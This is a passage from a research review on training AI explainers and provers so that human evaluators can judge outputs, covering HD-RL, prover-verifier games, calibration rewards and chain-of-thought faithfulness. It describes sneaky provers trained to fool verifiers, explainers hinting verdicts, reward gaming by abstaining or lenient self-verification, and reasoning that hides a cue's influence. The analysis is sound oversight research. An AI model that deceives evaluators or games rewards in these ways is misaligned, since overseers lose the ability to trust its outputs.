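HD-RL's lead over each of the others is too large to be due to chance. The third version shows that a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its explanations will help people judge correctly. Its own verdicts on test posts were right 85.7% of the time, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.6% of the time.

Training on AI preferences probably worked badly because the model that chose between explanations tended to pick those that described human traits, such as informal or emotional language. It picked such explanations for 83.6% of the AI-written posts, so the explainer learned to make AI posts look human.

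### How much did the explanations help?

The trial had no group that saw the posts without explanations, so it can't show how much HD-RL improved on people's unaided judgement. Two of its authors, Guo and Hullman, had defined an explanation's value by that comparison.

Other experiments suggest that most people would have done little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people couldn't tell AI-written news from human-written news. If the participants in the HD-RL trial were similar, its explanations raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

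Practice may account for part of that rise. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, without explanations, and asked which one a person had written. People who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one, so these figures aren't directly comparable with HD-RL's 63.7%. But volunteers in the first stage of the HD-RL study also received feedback after each decision, and accuracy in the trial rose slightly as people judged more posts.

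Differences in practice can't easily explain why HD-RL beat the other three versions, because people in every group judged about ten or eleven posts on average. The other explanations may have made people less accurate. People in all three of those groups scored below 50% on AI posts, which could mean that the explanations steered them towards answering "human". If so, HD-RL would lead partly because its explanations helped people and partly because the others misled them.

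The trial also needed a group that saw meaningless explanations. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for highlighting words that had influenced the model. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted.

The groups ranged from 119 to 230 people, a much wider spread than random assignment with equal chances would produce. This is harmless if the researchers deliberately assigned more people to some groups, but it could bias the comparison if people dropped out of some groups more often than others.

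**Hidden verdicts.** The template keeps the explainer from stating a verdict, but the explainer's wording can still reveal one. For one AI-written post, HD-RL told readers to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals". For a human-written post, it mentioned "grammatical awkwardness and non-idiomatic wording". Someone who notices the pattern, perhaps helped by feedback, can answer without reading the post. The reward encourages such hints because it depends only on whether people reach the right verdict.

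People seem to follow such hints. In the first stage of the study, they correctly judged 65.3% of AI posts when the explanation used words associated with AI, but 37.3% when it used words associated with people. The explanations weren't assigned independently of how hard the posts were to judge, so some of this difference may come from the posts themselves.

A hint that is usually right still makes people more accurate, but it gives them no way to notice when the explainer is wrong, which is when they most need help. People who copied the third version's verdicts, which were 85.7% accurate, would have done better than any group in the trial. Future trials could include a group that sees only the model's verdict, and could measure how often people reject a wrong hint.

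**Language models as stand-ins.** When Qwen 3.6 replaced the volunteers in the first stage, it judged 76.4% of the cases correctly, while people judged 51.3% correctly. It could often recognise AI writing regardless of the explanation, so its decisions revealed little about which explanations help people. This probably explains why simulated decisions made a poor reward. In Joshi and colleagues' work, small language models scored rationales, and those scores have the same weakness whenever the model has knowledge that people lack.

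### One guide for every case

A model can't use an explanation to hint at the verdict on a particular case if it has to write the explanation before seeing that case. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), Beth Barnes describes a proposal by Christiano in which a model learns a single guide that people apply to every case. The guide is meant to let people use what the model has learned from more data than they could study themselves.

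Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The developers want to label new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. They don't have the right labels for these, and the people helping them don't know what a husky looks like.

A neural network could learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule works on every labelled photograph but fails when the husky is on grass. A guide that describes huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves works in both cases. The two rules are equally accurate on the labelled photographs, but people find the description much more plausible.

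The training therefore looks for the guide $z$ with the highest value of

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the guide. In the second term, $D$ is the set of labelled photographs, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that people using the guide $z$ assign to the correct label $y$ for photograph $x$. The second term is HD-RL's reward without the floor, summed over all the cases that share one guide.

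The search covers far more guides than people could read, so models learn to imitate both kinds of human judgement. Once the search has found the best guide, people use it to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to label the rest as they would. People have already decided how a rule for snow applies to grass, so this last model doesn't have to extrapolate from one to the other.

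The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, and people give the correct label a probability of 95% when they use the snow rule and 90% when they use the description, which is harder to apply. The snow rule's lead in the second term is

$$100\,(\log 0.95-\log 0.90)\approx5.4.$$

The description wins only if people consider it more than about 220 times as plausible. With 1,000 photographs, they would have to consider it more than $10^{23}$ times as plausible. Plausibility can therefore affect which guide wins when both work about equally well, but it can't make up for a guide being noticeably harder to use.

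In a comment on the proposal, Richard Ngo objects that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple claims are, and that a guide would combine a great many claims. Barnes agrees that these judgements are imperfect, but replies that developers have no better standard than the judgement of people with AI assistance. Science also relies on judgements of plausibility, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data.

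Ngo also asks why developers shouldn't train a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answers that nothing would make those explanations match the model's actual reasoning. The model could use the snow rule while its explanation describes a wolf-like dog, and it would then fail on photos of dogs on grass. In the proposed method, people make the predictions using the guide, so a guide that omits something important leads to worse predictions and a lower score.

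The form of the guide is a harder problem. A text that contained everything a network knows about pictures would be extremely long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests using an annotated neural network as the guide. People could reject such a guide if they saw that a part labelled "snow" triggered the one labelled "husky" without any sign of ears or a tail. But the annotations have to be accurate, and nobody knows whether people could understand enough of a large network this way.

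Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm and reports no experiment. Simple guides have had little success at teaching people to spot AI writing. Milička and colleagues describe a study that gave people instructions, labelled examples or pairs of texts to compare. Only the labelled examples helped significantly, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* puts the resulting accuracy at about 55%. But researchers wrote those guides by hand and didn't search for the ones that worked best.

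### Helping readers judge how sure to be

Readers often need to know how likely a claim is to be true, not just whether to accept it. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write text that makes its readers calibrated.

After reading a paragraph $z$ by the model, the reader assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. If $f(z)_y$ is the probability they assign to the correct answer $y$, the model's reward is $\log f(z)_y$. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

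For example, suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A and a 40% chance of having condition B. A medical note that leaves the doctor 60% sure of A earns an average reward of −0.67, while a note that leaves the doctor 95% sure earns an average of −1.23. A reward for correct verdicts would average the same for both notes, because the doctor would choose A after either one and be right 60% of the time.

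Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs about the same topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to write such paragraphs directly. They then trained Llama further by reinforcement learning on trivia questions, using a trained model in place of the reader. In a biography of a Formula One engineer, for instance, the resulting model expressed 75% confidence about some of his employers and 50% about others.

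When people read the paragraphs and answered trivia questions, their confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did with text from a model trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

A model worked as a substitute reader here, although it had failed in HD-RL's task. One likely reason is that the paragraphs state their confidence in words, so the reader only has to extract it. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew. This instruction suits someone who depends entirely on the model, but the experiment therefore doesn't show how people combine the stated confidence with their own knowledge.

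Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on the reader's decision to accept or reject an answer. A model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, the listener, decided which to accept. The software removed the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to rely on how confident the response sounded. Training then favoured some outcomes over others:

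- The best outcomes were a correct answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it rejected, which counted equally.
- A correct answer that the listener rejected came next.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepted was worst.

Five people then judged answers that Mistral-7B had given before and after this training. The table leaves out questions whose answers they already knew.

| | Before | After |
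|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

The false positive rate fell from 76% to 41%, while people accepted almost as many correct answers as before. The result is promising, but it is based on five people and fewer than 80 answers from each version.

The model also learned to decline questions it couldn't answer. In a larger automated test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%. A rejected wrong answer earned the same reward as an accepted correct one, so saying it didn't know was an easy way for the model to do well.

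These explanations don't give readers anything to check. When the trained model was confident that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in December, its rationale was "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Readers who trust that tone will do well if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but otherwise they will accept its mistakes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also worry that people may find the tone annoying.

Later work has mostly left human readers out of the training. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to predict which of two images people prefer. It rewards correct predictions and also reasoning that leads an independent copy of the model to the right image. This improved accuracy, especially on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) use scoring rules like Band's to train a model's own stated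 confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards confidence that separates a model's better answers from its worse ones, so that a person can take over the cases where the model is least sure.

These methods are cheaper because they don't need human readers, but people can still misjudge how much to trust a well-calibrated model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that researchers also have to measure how people act on what a model tells them.

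### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rewards depend on ground truth. Shu and colleagues knew which posts humans had written because those posts were older than ChatGPT, and Band and colleagues used trivia questions with published answers. But people most need explanations for outputs that nobody can yet judge.

Developers can sometimes create examples for which they know the right answer, as McAleese and colleagues did by having contractors insert bugs into working code. To train a model to explain stories, developers could have another model disguise passages from known novels, then mix these with original work. This would teach the explainer to expose the kinds of copying the developers thought of, but perhaps not other problems, such as a hidden message. Barnes points out that developers can also answer some questions by running an experiment or waiting to see whether a prediction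 comes true.

Another option is to train on cases with known answers and hope that the explanations remain useful on others. Band and colleagues' tests on science questions and biographies are encouraging, but people could look up those answers too. For questions that no one can answer, training may not favour the explainer that leads people to the truth, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues illustrate with their two reporters. Imitative generalisation is meant to avoid this by having people, rather than a model, decide how the lessons of the known cases apply to new ones.

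Expert verdicts can also be used in place of the truth, and they are better than ordinary evaluators' snap judgements if the experts have more time or knowledge. But where the experts are wrong, the reward again measures approval. If they had failed to recognise the novel and labelled the plagiarised story original, the explanation naming the novel would get a reward of 0.3, and the one praising the plot would get 0.8.

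## Training against a verifier that a second model tries to fool

HD-RL trained its explainer against a fixed simulator of human readers, so with enough training the explainer could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. In a prover-verifier game, developers repeatedly retrain the simulated evaluator on outputs from a model rewarded for fooling it. A model that writes honest solutions therefore has to convince an evaluator that has already been trained on many deceptive ones.

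### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up the game between two neural networks. The prover sends a message $e$ about an input $x$. The verifier, which is weaker but trusted, then answers a yes-or-no question about $x$. The verifier tries to give the right answer $y$, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whether or not that is right. Each minimises a loss:

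$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,e)\big],\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{yes}\mid x,e)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer. If the right answer is "yes", both networks want the same thing, and the prover gains by sending good evidence. If it is "no", the prover has to deceive.

In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a plus sign of a certain colour but could examine only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

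A verifier can be accurate during training just because it recognises some quirk in the prover's messages. To check for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, and also the messages directly, to get a "yes". The verifier accepted almost no false claims, whereas one trained with a prover that always helped it accepted all of them.

Whether the game can work depends on who commits to a strategy first and whether they have seen the question by then. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orderings.

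| Who commits first | Orderings | What happens in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, but the verifier has already seen the question | 4 | The verifier settles on the right answer and ignores the prover |
| The prover | 1 | The prover sends messages that contain no information |
| Both at once | 1 | A reliable protocol is stable, but so is ignoring the prover |
| The verifier | 2 | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |

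If the verifier commits first, for example by announcing that it will accept a partial sudoku solution only with a complete valid grid, the prover can do no better than supply the grid. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in the prover's messages that separates true claims from false ones, so the prover does best to leave no such pattern.

### The version for language models

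Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The same prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky, and it is rewarded for convincing solutions that are correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier scores one solution at a time, whereas the judge of a debate sees both sides together.

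Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier starts from its original state and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of each, drawn from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts from its original state and trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, playing each role half the time.
3. Its solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

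The two players train on different halves of the problems, and developers need to know the right answer to every problem.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about what the word "lemonade" reveals. A later problem asked for the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. The sneaky prover set out every step clearly but divided wrongly, getting 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it calculated the cost of four gallons instead of three.

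### What the theorem guarantees

Let $v$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be 1 if a solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem requires the prover's reward $r(v,q)$ to satisfy

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2.$$

The prover must therefore prioritize its role over being convincing. The theorem also assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution, and that the verifier commits first and the prover then responds as well as possible. Under these assumptions, the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

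If the verifier gave even one wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would lose, so a verifier that accounts for this gives every wrong solution a score of zero. But the proof assumes that the verifier can avoid every mistake, which a small network may not be able to do. Real provers also can't represent every function, and training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

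Kirchner and colleagues got the best results in practice with a reward that doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. For each problem, they subtracted the average verifier score from each solution's score. The table shows the helpful prover's resulting reward.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 above average | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 above average | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 below average | −1 |
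| Wrong | 0.5 below average | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore loses less reward for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. A tiny classifier could tell them apart, so the verifier could probably do well by recognising the style instead of finding the error. Under the first reward, the styles became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

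### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the game also helped people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without calculators or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, and never learned which of their judgements were right.

The contractors could reliably judge solutions by the original prover, which had trained on maths that included human-written derivations. A prover trained only to get the right answer became far more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. They had a strict time limit, so some of this decline may be due to the extra reading.

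The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as the original prover's, and the helpful prover was substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax.

These judgements covered the helpful prover's honest mistakes but not the sneaky prover's deliberate ones. Evidence on those comes from an earlier pilot study, in which ten people had a minute per solution and judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this study may be flawed, because people saw the rounds in order over a month and could have improved with practice or become tired, and tiredness alone could explain the decline. If the decline is real, the small verifier is a good stand-in for people in one respect, but the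 training also made a model better at deceiving them.

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings were to blame instead.

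Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still fool the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fifth round.

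### Separating the answer from its justification

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at about 20 percentage points. Accuracy was 60% after the game, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues had suspected that their experiment overstated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its justification. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to explain the result.

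Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A translator then rewrote each of the solver's solutions for the verifier, and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier. A sneaky translator tried to justify a wrong answer, and was told the correct one so that it could avoid it. Their theorem links equilibrium to completeness, soundness and a translator that always keeps the solver's answer. They call such a translator "faithful", though it needn't report how the solver reached that answer. Completeness no longer requires every answer to be correct, only that the verifier accept the correct ones.

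The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy disappeared, but this was almost certain to happen because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A translator that copied the answer after a page of nonsense would have scored just as well, so the score doesn't show whether the explanations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the explanations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They did not run a study with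 people.

The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover, as Kim and Lee note, had no chance to reason before writing its proof. This could account for much of the loss.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to explain those answers too. For wrong answers, the translator received less reward for its most convincing explanations than for moderately convincing ones. But any explanation that the verifier scored above the average of the translator's attempts still received more reward than one below it, so the translator had no incentive to make a wrong answer look wrong.

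Other evidence suggests that a model can become more legible without losing accuracy even when it both solves the problem and explains the solution. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the answer from its reasoning and had a second model work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two answers matched, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training for correct answers alone made the reasoning sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding a reward for sufficiency made it sufficient more often and left accuracy about the same.

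Yu and colleagues worried that the model would earn this reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when they removed any paraphrases of the question. Sufficiency is a much weaker measure than soundness, because reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer gets the highest score, and no sneaky prover searches for reasoning that would mislead the reader.

### Can people check what a small model can check?

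Games with a small verifier help people only if people can check what the verifier can. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well legibility carried over to people, and their main human study is the best evidence that it does. But most adults can check grade-school maths given enough time, so the study tested people who were short of time, not people who found the maths too hard to check. The verifier had also trained on many solutions marked right or wrong, while the contractors got no feedback, so it could have learned to rely on signs of error that a person wouldn't notice.

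The reasoning that teaches small models best can also be hard for people to follow, as Bhambri and colleagues found.

The assumption may also hold better in some subjects than in others. Roytburg and colleagues, who found that more accurate reasoning models tended to write reasoning that was less helpful to weaker ones, also tested whether helpful reasoning is easier to check. They gave weak models complete solutions, some with planted errors, and asked whether each was right. The results varied by subject:

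- **Competition maths.** When a model's reasoning was more helpful, a larger share of the weak checker's objections were justified (a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). It also caught more of the wrong solutions (0.62 and 0.71).
- **Law-school logic puzzles.** With planted errors, its objections were again more often justified (0.82), but it caught no more of the wrong solutions.
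- **Graduate-level science.** Neither relationship survived once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning.

On the logic puzzles, more helpful reasoning therefore reduced false alarms without reducing the false positive rate. On the science questions, the checkers probably lacked the facts they needed, and clear reasoning can't supply facts that a reader can't confirm. These correlations are based on only about a dozen models, and no people took part.

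Planted errors can also make checking look easier than it is. The weak checker was scored on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of success. On maths solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the models, it scored 0.83 when the errors were planted and 0.47 when they were the model's own. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models failed, so the difficulty of those problems may explain some of the drop.

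People also make mistakes while carrying out a check that they understand perfectly well. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include this in a theory of how a person can question a model about one claim. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Suppose that each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, and that the person wrongly fails a good detail 1% of the time. After 44 checks, a false claim has about a 1% chance of surviving, but a true one has only a 64% chance:

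$$0.9^{44}\approx0.01,\qquad 0.99^{44}\approx0.64.$$

A program that carried out every check correctly would accept all the true claims. But a protocol that suits a small verifier may be too long for a person, even if every step is easy.

Splitting a claim into small checks can still help. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which a person can reliably do several small checks but not one large check requiring the same total effort. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used language models in place of people, so they don't show how reliable people's checks would be.

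### Models that assess their own proofs

A prover could also check its own work and tell the evaluator what it found. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and follow each one with an assessment of its flaws. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

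Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier to predict scores that mathematicians had given to sample proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one that was fundamentally flawed. The verifier could predict a low score correctly but justify it with a flaw that didn't exist, so they trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also assigned these quality scores, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than a fresh assessment by mathematicians would be.

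The verifier then supplied the rewards for the prover. If $s$ is the verifier's score for a proof, $s'$ the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, a response in the required format earns

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

The table shows the rewards when the self-assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
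|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw that the verifier has found than for denying it, and a higher reward for a good proof than for a flawed one with an honest assessment. The self-assessment doesn't lower the proof's own score, which avoids the conflict in Christiano's proposal for rewarding disclosure. But if the verifier misses a fatal flaw, the prover gets 1.00 for claiming that the proof is complete and at most 0.76 for revealing the flaw. The reward therefore encourages the prover to predict the verifier's verdict, which differs from being honest in exactly the cases where an evaluator most needs a warning.

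Shao and colleagues tried to make such cases rarer by improving the verifier as the prover improved. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. They then trained the next verifier on the results, which entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds.

With a great deal of computation, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether these self-assessments helped readers judge the proofs.

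*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also describes a verifier trained with a meta-verifier's rewards. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. If each check accepts a flawed proof half the time and a sound one 95% of the time, eight independent checks would all accept 0.4% of flawed proofs and 66% of sound ones. Checks by the same model aren't independent, so more than 0.4% of flawed proofs will pass.

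Learning to check proofs and answers can make a model better at writing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers also made it better at producing them. That training relied on known correct answers. When a model's own verdicts supply the reward instead, it can earn more reward either by improving its work or by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the second outcome "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything it writes and stops learning from its mistakes.

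Keeping the writing and the checking in separate conversations doesn't fully solve this problem. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open mathematical problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs, in separate calls. The checker didn't have access to the prover's reasoning, but it still tended to reason in the same way and often missed subtle flaws. Its developers later made the verification stage more independent of the prover.

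## Rewarding explanations that let people predict the model

The rewards described so far depend on whether someone judges a single output correctly. Researchers also consider an explanation useful if someone who has read it can predict what the model would do with other inputs, a property they call simulatability.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding mistake by Google's model Gemma 3 27B. A function in a script had parameters named "max" and "min", and returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

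The same bad rule can produce right answers. If the programmer had written the function in the usual way, it would have returned 2 to 9, and an evaluator who checked Gemma's answer would have found nothing wrong. An explanation that Gemma relied on the names would let the evaluator predict its mistakes in other scripts. But they would still have to do the arithmetic to know whether "2 to 9" is right for this script, because a model can be predictably wrong. Simulatability therefore helps an auditor more than a user judging one answer, although the user would at least know what to check.

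### Early measures

In the first measures, a simulator, either a person or another model, predicted the model's output for the same input that the explanation was about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that the simulator's accuracy can mislead, because the simulator may guess the output from the input alone or the explanation may reveal it. For example, the explanation "The answer is B" makes prediction easy but says nothing about how the model works.

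Let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator predicts output $i$ correctly from the input and the explanation, and $b_i$ be 1 if it does so from the input alone. Hase and colleagues put an example in the leaking group $L$ if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone, and otherwise in the group $N$. Their score gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in L}(a_i-b_i)+\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in N}(a_i-b_i)\Big].$$

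Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but the score is 5.

Explanations commonly leak the answer. Those written by people did so about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% of the time when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The human explanations still scored 14.7 points on the first task and 4.3 on the second, and the best model's explanations scored roughly as well.

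Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for giving the answer away. In one version, the reward for explaining output $y$ was

$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(y\mid e),$$

where $p$ is the probability the simulator gives to $y$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance. That version trained unstably. A second way of optimising the same goal was steadier, but it improved the score significantly in only one of four cases.

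Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations didn't track the score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, so rewarding high ratings would favour explanations that restate the answer.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), avoided leakage by providing explanations only during training, not at test time. They measured the value of the explanations as the difference in accuracy on new cases between a student model trained with them and one trained without them. They compare this to an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions. The committee's explanations of those decisions should help the applicant predict new ones, but an explanation such as "We received far too many applications" would not.

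In one test, the student predicted people's verdicts on film reviews, and the explanations were passages those people had highlighted. Training the student to attend to these passages raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 examples, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. When the researchers corrupted the highlights, the student did worse.

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), by Fernandes and colleagues, trains an explainer to increase this gain. A student model learns from the current explanations, then predicts the teacher model's outputs on examples without explanations. The method adjusts the explainer in the way that would have made the student more accurate, and repeats. A measure in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also compares models trained with and without explanations. It uses only explanations that pick out parts of the input, because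 free text could leak the answer.

A student model can be trained on hundreds of explanations, more than people will study. Pruthi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which human students saw only 16 or 32 examples, too few to show which of many kinds of explanation worked better.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Current training methods mostly use counterfactual simulation, in which the simulator predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. An explanation that only restates the original answer helps less here, because the new answer may be different. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the explanation's effect by having the simulator predict twice, first with the original question and answer, then with the explanation added.

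Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a cue to a two-option question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one option. Run the model with and without the cue.
2. Show a second language model the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. This simulator predicts what the model answered without the cue.
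3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Train the model to produce the reasoning that worked and avoid the reasoning that failed. Cases in which the reasoning itself helped or misled the simulator get different weights from the rest.

In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought it wasn't. The model answered "no" both before and after training. In its original reasoning, it didn't mention her opinion as an influence. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." From this, an evaluator could see that the model would have answered "yes" if she hadn't given her opinion.

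The simulator's accuracy improved by 35 points for planted cues. On one set of questions, it identified 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Accuracy improved by only 2 points when a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions. Training on cues didn't help with these varied changes, and it helped little with cues that pointed away from an option, such as a note marking one as incorrect.

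Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. Let $I$ be 1 if it does, and $M$ be 1 if the model's explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

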